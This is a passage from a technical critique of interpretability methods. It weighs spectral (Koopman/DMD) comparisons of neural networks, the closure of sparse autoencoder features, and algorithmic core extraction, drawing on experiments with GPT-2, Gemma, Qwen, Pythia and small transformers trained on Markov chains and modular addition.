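Ranking the pairs by distance worked better. The chance that a random cross-family pair is further apart than a random replica pair (the AUC) was 0.75 using the distance between the worst-matched eigenvalues and 0.84 using a Wasserstein distance. In the middle layers, the AUC rose to 0.97, and the median Wasserstein distance was 3.9 times the floor for replica pairs and 9.2 times the floor for other pairs.

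These figures come from very few networks. At the middle depth, three replica pairs and 12 cross-family pairs allow 36 comparisons, so an AUC of 0.97 means one comparison came out in the wrong order. Nine of the cross-family pairs compare a version of Pythia with one of the same three models. The families also differ in training text and, in most cases, in size, so the ranking can't confirm Dhor and Chen's suggestion that the spectrum responds to architecture. Testing that would require training several seeds of each of two architectures on the same text.

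They recommend replacing the noise floor with the distances among seed replicas of the models under comparison. This is the right baseline, as it is for training runs, but few researchers could retrain an 8-billion-parameter model several times. For now, the method is practical mainly for small models and for families with published replicas.

Two systems with equal eigenvalues can respond differently to a disturbance, which may grow temporarily in one and simply decay in the other, as in the earlier comparison of DSA with eigenvalue matching. An exact match between two models' spectra therefore doesn't justify the conclusion in Dhor and Chen's preprint that the models are indistinguishable under small interventions. They reason that the operations built from the models' modes form equivalent algebras, but that equivalence depends only on the number of distinct eigenvalues. It also holds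 between a model with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 and one with 0.3 and 0.2.

### Are autoencoder features less stable because they are not closed?

Dhor and Chen argue that sparse autoencoders learn different features in different runs because nothing in their training makes the features closed under the network's layers. If so, 32 autoencoder features should predict their own values at the next layer worse than 32 observables from the main dictionary do. The initial results agreed with this. The table gives the relative prediction errors.

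| Model | Main dictionary | Random directions | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.636 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.177 | 0.447 | 0.544 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.154 | 0.382 | 0.524 |

Before running the full comparison, they committed to the criterion that this order, with the main dictionary best and the autoencoder worst, should hold clearly in at least 80 per cent of 75 combinations of model, layer, dictionary size and method of choosing features. It held in 49 per cent.

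The result depended on which features Dhor and Chen chose. The autoencoders have between 16,000 and 65,000 features, and the table uses the most frequently active ones, which had a median error 2.05 times that of the main dictionary. With the features whose activity varies most, the ratio was 0.70 and the autoencoder did better in every case. High-variance features probably resemble principal directions, which the main dictionary also contains. Some sets of autoencoder features are therefore far from closed, including the frequent ones that people are most likely to inspect, but not all sets are.

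The spectra fitted with frequent features were also less reproducible between halves of the data in eight of nine layers. The exception was a late layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, where the main dictionary became unstable. Dhor and Chen had set that dictionary's random Fourier features for models with shorter hidden vectors. They chose not to adjust them for each model, because tuning them until the results looked right would have made the results depend on the analyst in the way they criticise.

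To test causation, they trained new autoencoders on GPT-2 small with a penalty for features that aren't closed. With a moderate penalty, the prediction error fell from 0.438 to 0.333 and the distance between split-half spectra fell by 41 per cent. But the agreement between features from different training seeds also fell, from 0.526 to 0.428. The penalty therefore made the eigenvalues more reproducible but the features less so, which is evidence against the idea that features vary between seeds because they aren't closed.

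### Do the modes reveal a mechanism?

A reproducible spectrum could still help explain a network if its modes matched the parts that produce a behaviour. Dhor and Chen tested this on indirect-object identification. In this task, a model reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the book to" and should continue with "Anna", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to particular attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Some of these heads copy the correct name to the output, and others suppress the repeated one.

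The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.23 over 4,096 prompts. At layer 9, Dhor and Chen fitted a larger dictionary of 128 observables and used a linear regression to translate its modes into directions in the hidden vector. They then removed the modes that seemed to contribute most to the logit difference and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of principal or random directions.

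| Directions removed | Koopman modes | Principal directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% of the logit difference lost | 60% lost |
| 32 | 41% lost | 67% lost |

Random directions never removed more than 7 per cent. The modes clearly carry information about the task, but principal directions, which need no dynamical model, carry more. However, the comparison favours principal directions. They hold the most variance by construction, so removing eight of them probably changes the hidden vector more than removing eight modes does. A fairer comparison would match the size of the change.

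The modes didn't correspond to the known attention heads either. Dhor and Chen added modes one at a time to cover the directions in which the name-copying heads write, aiming for an overlap of 0.8. After 96 of the 128 modes, the overlap was 0.260, compared with 0.125 for a random subspace. The overlap was only slightly higher for the other types of head they tested.

The 16 modes that contributed most also changed with the data. Their median agreement between independent samples of text was only 0.290, so repeating the analysis on new text would largely identify different components. Closely spaced eigenvalues are one likely reason. For example, a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 0.900 and 0.903 has a gap like the smallest one in GPT-2 small. Changing both off-diagonal zeros to 0.003 moves each eigenvalue by less than 0.002 but rotates the eigenvectors by 32 degrees. This sensitivity is why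 the theorem's bound for eigenvectors divides by the gap between eigenvalues.

### The argument from non-normality

Dhor and Chen offer a more general reason why stable eigenvalues need not come with readable modes. Principal directions are always orthogonal, so if all of them were also eigenvectors of A, A would be normal. The fitted matrices are non-normal, with condition numbers of 79 for GPT-2 small, 38 for Gemma-2-2B and 495 for Qwen3-8B-Base, so their modes and the principal directions can't all coincide. (The convergence results list 53 for Qwen3-8B-Base at the same layer and dictionary size, which is still far from the value of 1 for a normal matrix.) They conclude that the parts of a model one can identify reliably differ from the parts one can read.

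The first half of this argument is sound but weak, because it shows only that at least one principal direction isn't a mode. The paper illustrates how large the mismatch can be with the matrix (0.9, c; 0, 0.5) driven by random inputs. When c is large enough to give a condition number of about 500, the smaller principal direction lies 89.7 degrees from the nearest mode. But the larger principal direction, which accounts for almost all the variance, lies within 0.04 degrees of a mode. This example gives no reason to expect the ablation result, in which the leading principal directions did better than the modes.

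The theorem also assumes that every eigenvalue is inside the unit circle, so that the system has a steady distribution of states. But the eigenvalues that matched the growth of the hidden vectors range from 1.107 to 1.291, so they lie outside it. Dhor and Chen grant that the theorem describes an idealised system, and that it predicts only that the two sets of directions differ, not which is more useful. They still write that the modes fail on this task in exactly the way a non-normal system must, which is more than the theorem supports.

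The same stability condition limits the paper's last theorem, which bounds the error from keeping only a few modes of the fitted model. The bound is tighter when attention outputs concentrate in few directions, and in Qwen3-8B-Base the effective number of directions is 10.8 out of 4,096. But when A has eigenvalues outside the unit circle, an analyst would first have to scale it down, which weakens the bound.

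A further experiment explains more directly why principal directions do better than the modes. Principal directions are the best possible summary of the layer they are computed from, so Dhor and Chen tested whether they lose their advantage when the target is a later layer. They predicted later hidden vectors from a limited number of directions at an earlier layer and scored each choice from 0, for the best possible directions, to 1, for random ones. Principal directions beat the modes by 0.48 when the target was one layer ahead, but by only 0.12 when it was nine layers ahead. The gap almost closed, but the modes never did better. Two further tests of whether the modes influence the answer more than principal directions do in later layers were inconclusive.

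## Can networks with equal spectra compute different functions?

Conjugacy depends only on the networks' internal dynamics, not on their outputs, so two networks can have identical internal dynamics and still compute different functions. They can also compute the same function with different internal dynamics. Linear recurrent networks are simple enough to show both cases exactly.

### Same dynamics, different outputs

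A linear recurrent network with input u, state x and output y follows

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, yₖ = Cxₖ.

Suppose the network starts with every state at zero and receives a single pulse of size 1. The pulse sets the state to B, and each later step multiplies the state by A. The outputs are therefore CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. This pulse response also determines the output for any other input, because a linear network's response to several pulses is the sum of its responses to each.

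Let A be diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and let B = (1, 1), so that a pulse adds 1 to both states. A network with readout C = (1, 0) has response 0.9ᵏ after k steps, and one with C = (0, 1) has response 0.5ᵏ, which decays much faster. Because both networks have the same A and B, the same inputs put them in the same state at every step. No comparison of hidden activity can distinguish them, including InputDSA, which compares A and B but not C.

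We can also change the spectrum without changing the function by adding a third state with eigenvalue 0.99 that doesn't affect the other two. If no input reaches this state, it stays at zero and DMD can't detect its eigenvalue. If inputs reach it but the readout gives it no weight, it varies without affecting the output, and DMD detects its eigenvalue like any other.

### Minimal networks

A linear network is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other, and observable if a record of its inputs and outputs determines its state. Willems (2008), in *Linear State Space Systems & Realization Theory*, gives a test for each. In a network with n state variables, the matrix with blocks B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B must have rank n for controllability, and the stack of C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ must have rank n for observability.

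A network can be uncontrollable even when B has no zeros. Suppose two separate states both have eigenvalue 0.9 and both receive the input with weight 1. The input changes both by the same amount, so it can't affect the difference between them, and the network isn't controllable. If both start at zero, they stay equal, and one state could replace the pair.

Only the part of a network that is both controllable and observable affects its response from rest. A network consisting of nothing else is a minimal realisation of its function, meaning that no linear network with fewer states computes the same one. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, states that a constant change of basis connects any two minimal realisations of the same function. If T is the change of basis, the second network has the matrices

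TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹.

Kalman worked in continuous time, but the result also holds for discrete steps. Two minimal linear networks that compute the same function therefore have the same eigenvalues and Jordan structure, so minimal networks with different spectra compute different functions. The slow and fast networks are consistent with this because neither is minimal. Each ignores one state, and removing that state leaves a single eigenvalue, 0.9 for the slow network and 0.5 for the fast one.

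Networks with equal spectra can compute different functions, even when they are minimal. With the same A and B as before, the readouts (1, 1) and (1, −1) both use both states. The readout (1, 1) gives the pulse response 0.9ᵏ + 0.5ᵏ, which starts at 2 and falls, while (1, −1) gives 0.9ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ, which starts at 0 and climbs to 0.604 before it decays. When the eigenvalues are distinct, the pulse response is a weighted sum of their powers. Each weight depends on how strongly the input excites the corresponding mode and how strongly the readout uses it, which the spectrum doesn't specify.

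The change of basis T need not be orthogonal either. The matrices (0.9, 0; 0, 0.5) and (0.9, 5; 0, 0.5) have a DSA distance of 4.81, but they can belong to two minimal networks that compute exactly the same function.

The parts of a network that don't affect its function can still matter in practice. An unread state with eigenvalue 1.1 leaves the output unchanged but grows until it overflows. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed inaccurate stability analyses on input-output descriptions that omit such modes.

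### What changes in a nonlinear network

In a nonlinear network, a single pulse response no longer determines the function. Compare these two networks:

x → 0.9x + u, with output x²
x → 0.81x + u, with output x.

A pulse of size 1 produces the response 0.81ᵏ in both networks. A pulse of size −1 produces 0.81ᵏ in the network with the squared output but −0.81ᵏ in the other. The networks also have different eigenvalues on the coordinate x, even though they respond identically to the positive pulse.

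Observability can now also depend on the input. With the squared output and no further input, the states 1 and −1 produce the same outputs forever. A pulse of 1 at the next step takes them to 1.9 and 0.1, so their outputs differ. The states that inputs can reach may also form a curved surface instead of a subspace, and equivalent networks may be related by a nonlinear relabelling, like the two seven-state counters.

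The linear theory still gives a good reason to look first at the part of a network that a task uses. Trained networks usually have far more units than one task needs, and a language model performs many tasks with the same layers. Activity that has no effect on the task adds eigenvalues to the spectrum, which could make equivalent networks look different. This may be one reason the whole-layer spectra of the Pythia seed replicas didn't match.

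### Extracting a task's subspace

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, uses the idea of minimal realisation to look for the subspace of a transformer's activations that a task depends on. The method, algorithmic core extraction (ACE), works on one layer at a time:

1. Record the hidden vectors for many inputs, subtract their mean, and put them in the rows of a matrix H.
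2. For each input, compute how sensitive the task's outputs are to small changes in the hidden vector. Stack these derivatives in a matrix J.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of HJᵀ. A direction in which the activations never vary contributes nothing to this product, and neither does a direction that the outputs ignore.
4. Keep the r leading left singular vectors, Uᵣ. The "algorithmic core" is the subspace spanned by the columns of HᵀUᵣ.

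The procedure uses variation in activity and sensitivity as proxies for controllability and observability, respectively. In a linear system it would reduce to balanced truncation, a standard way of simplifying control models. Schiffman notes that transformers have no exact decomposition like the one for linear systems.

Two interventions then test the core. The first keeps only the part of each hidden vector that lies in the core, and the core counts as sufficient if the network still performs the task. The second removes that part, and the core counts as necessary if performance falls to about chance.

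A core can pass both tests and still give the wrong eigenvalue. The slow network's output depends only on the state with eigenvalue 0.9. When independent random inputs drive the network, its two states are correlated because both receive the same inputs, so step 4 mixes some of the unread state into the core. For r = 1, the core lies along (1, 0.35) instead of (1, 0). Keeping only the core gives an output that has a correlation of 0.99 with the original, and removing it leaves about 1 per cent of the output's variance. But a linear fit to the core coordinate gives an eigenvalue of 0.85 instead of 0.9.

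### Transformers trained on a Markov chain

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict the next symbol in a random sequence. The four possible symbols are arranged in a cycle. At each step, the current symbol repeats with probability 0.75, and otherwise the next one in the cycle follows. The transition matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5.

In each transformer, ACE found a three-dimensional core within the 64-dimensional hidden vectors. Schiffman fitted a matrix that maps the core coordinates at one position in the sequence to those at the next. For every seed, its two complex eigenvalues matched the chain's to two decimal places. The table gives the remaining eigenvalue and the results of the two interventions:

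| | Markov chain | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real eigenvalue | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy with only the core | – | 74.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Accuracy without the core | – | 26.1% | 23.7% | 24.7% |

The full networks also scored 74.8 per cent, where chance is 25 per cent and the best possible score is 75 per cent. Subtracting the mean removes the eigenvalue 1. The spectra, described as identical in the abstract, agree to within 0.03. The cores lay in almost perpendicular subspaces, as random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space usually do.

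The spectra clearly agree across training runs here, but the sequence alone could produce that agreement. Suppose a network's hidden vector only identifies the current symbol, using four vectors that span three dimensions once centred. The expected next vector is then an average of the four, weighted by the chain's transition probabilities. A linear fit therefore returns the chain's eigenvalues, whichever four vectors the network uses. These eigenvalues come from the input, as they did in the example where DMD attributed a drifting stimulus to a recurrent unit.

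A network trained to repeat the current symbol rather than predict the next one could therefore have the same spectrum. The accuracy tests wouldn't distinguish the two networks either. Each symbol repeats with probability 0.75, so the best guess for the next symbol is always the current one, and copying achieves the maximum accuracy.

Schiffman interprets the cores as representing the chain's dynamics, and suggests that shared cores may reflect the process that generated the data. To test whether the network contributes anything to the eigenvalues, one could feed the trained transformers sequences from a different chain and refit the matrix. If the eigenvalues change to match the new chain, they describe the input sequence rather than the network.

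### Transformers trained on modular addition

The second experiment used three two-layer transformers that learned to add two numbers modulo 53. They grokked after about 800 epochs, and around the same time ACE began to find small cores that were necessary and sufficient.

With no sequence to follow, Schiffman defined a step as adding 1 to the answer. For each answer from 0 to 52, he averaged the core coordinates over all test examples with that answer, then fitted a matrix that maps each average to the next. Before grokking, the matrix's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. At grokking they moved onto the circle, which means the averages for successive answers are related by rotations. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but Schiffman's fit recovered the rotations without assuming them.

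The three networks each used several rotation frequencies, and these differed between seeds, so their spectra didn't match. A spectral distance would separate the networks even though they all learned the same function.

The frequencies also changed with further training. With weight decay left on for 20,000 epochs, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off shortly after grokking, the cores stayed small. Weight decay can produce a larger core because it penalises squared weights. If one frequency with amplitude 1 separates the answers well enough, two equally effective frequencies with amplitude ½ separate them equally well with half the penalty.

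This redundancy makes "the part that the task uses" hard to define. As training continued, the number of dimensions needed to perform the task stayed about the same, but Schiffman had to remove more and more dimensions to stop the network from performing it. The size and spectrum of these cores depend on how long the network was trained, whereas a minimal linear realisation has a fixed number of states.

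If training continues until every network uses all 26 frequencies, their spectra will match, but this match will be uninformative. Suppose the 53 averages span 52 dimensions, the most they can after centring. Some matrix then maps each average exactly to the next and returns every average to its starting point after 53 steps. Its eigenvalues must be the 53rd roots of unity other than 1, which form 26 pairs, however the averages are arranged. Schiffman checked the rotations on transitions left out of the fit, but counted frequencies from fits that used all the transitions. The result at grokking is more informative because a perfect fit isn't guaranteed when the core has about 15 dimensions.

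The fit also uses only the answers, not the inputs that produced them. A network that subtracts modulo 53 has the same 53 possible answers as one that adds, so the two could have exactly the same spectrum.

### Does selecting the subspace build in the agreement?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a criticism or replication of these experiments. They may be circular, because ACE selects directions for their effect on the task and the experiments then show that those directions matter for the task. Schiffman partly answers this by pointing out that ACE orders the directions before any intervention. For the Markov chain, a threshold on the singular values also set the number of directions.

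For modular addition, the interventions helped determine the core's size, so a core of that size was partly guaranteed to pass them. ACE's ordering of the directions is still informative. At epoch 2,000, its first 10 directions were enough to perform the task, compared with an average of 44 when Schiffman took directions from the same space in random order. Disabling the task required removing 18 directions in ACE's order and 49 in random order.

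A separate problem is that cores from different runs should have correlated coordinates even if the networks compute their outputs differently, because all the runs learn to produce the same outputs and ACE selects directions by their effect on those outputs. With a linear readout, a core also can't have more dimensions than there are independent outputs, so it must be small when there are only four symbols.

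Schiffman repeated the Markov experiment with 12 seeds and compared the cores using canonical correlations, which measure how well the best-matched combinations of coordinates agree. The first two correlations were high even between random three-dimensional subspaces, at 0.89 and 0.65. The third was 0.95 for ACE cores from trained networks, 0.45 for cores from untrained networks and 0.16 for random subspaces, so training increases the agreement between cores.

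Selecting cores for their relevance to the outputs doesn't seem to explain why the Markov spectra match. Principal component analysis, which ignores the outputs, found almost the same cores and also recovered the chain's eigenvalues. Selecting for relevance also doesn't force spectra to agree, since the modular-addition cores had different frequencies.

Schiffman notes that a core can pass both intervention tests even if the rest of the hidden vector carries task information, or if the altered vectors are unlike any the network normally produces. On indirect-object identification, cores extracted from the last token of six pretrained language models were sufficient for the behaviour, but removing them left most of it intact.

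Extracting cores at both the repeated name and the last token worked better, and allowed a comparison that doesn't rely on eigenvalues. Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts the core at the last token from the core at the repeated name, then changed the core at the name and measured the effect at the last token. A model's own matrix explained 77 per cent of the change on average. A matrix fitted to another model explained 60 per cent after a linear alignment of the two models' cores, and almost nothing when the alignment was shuffled. This is more direct evidence of a shared computation than matching spectra, because it tests whether one network's matrix predicts the effect of an intervention in another.
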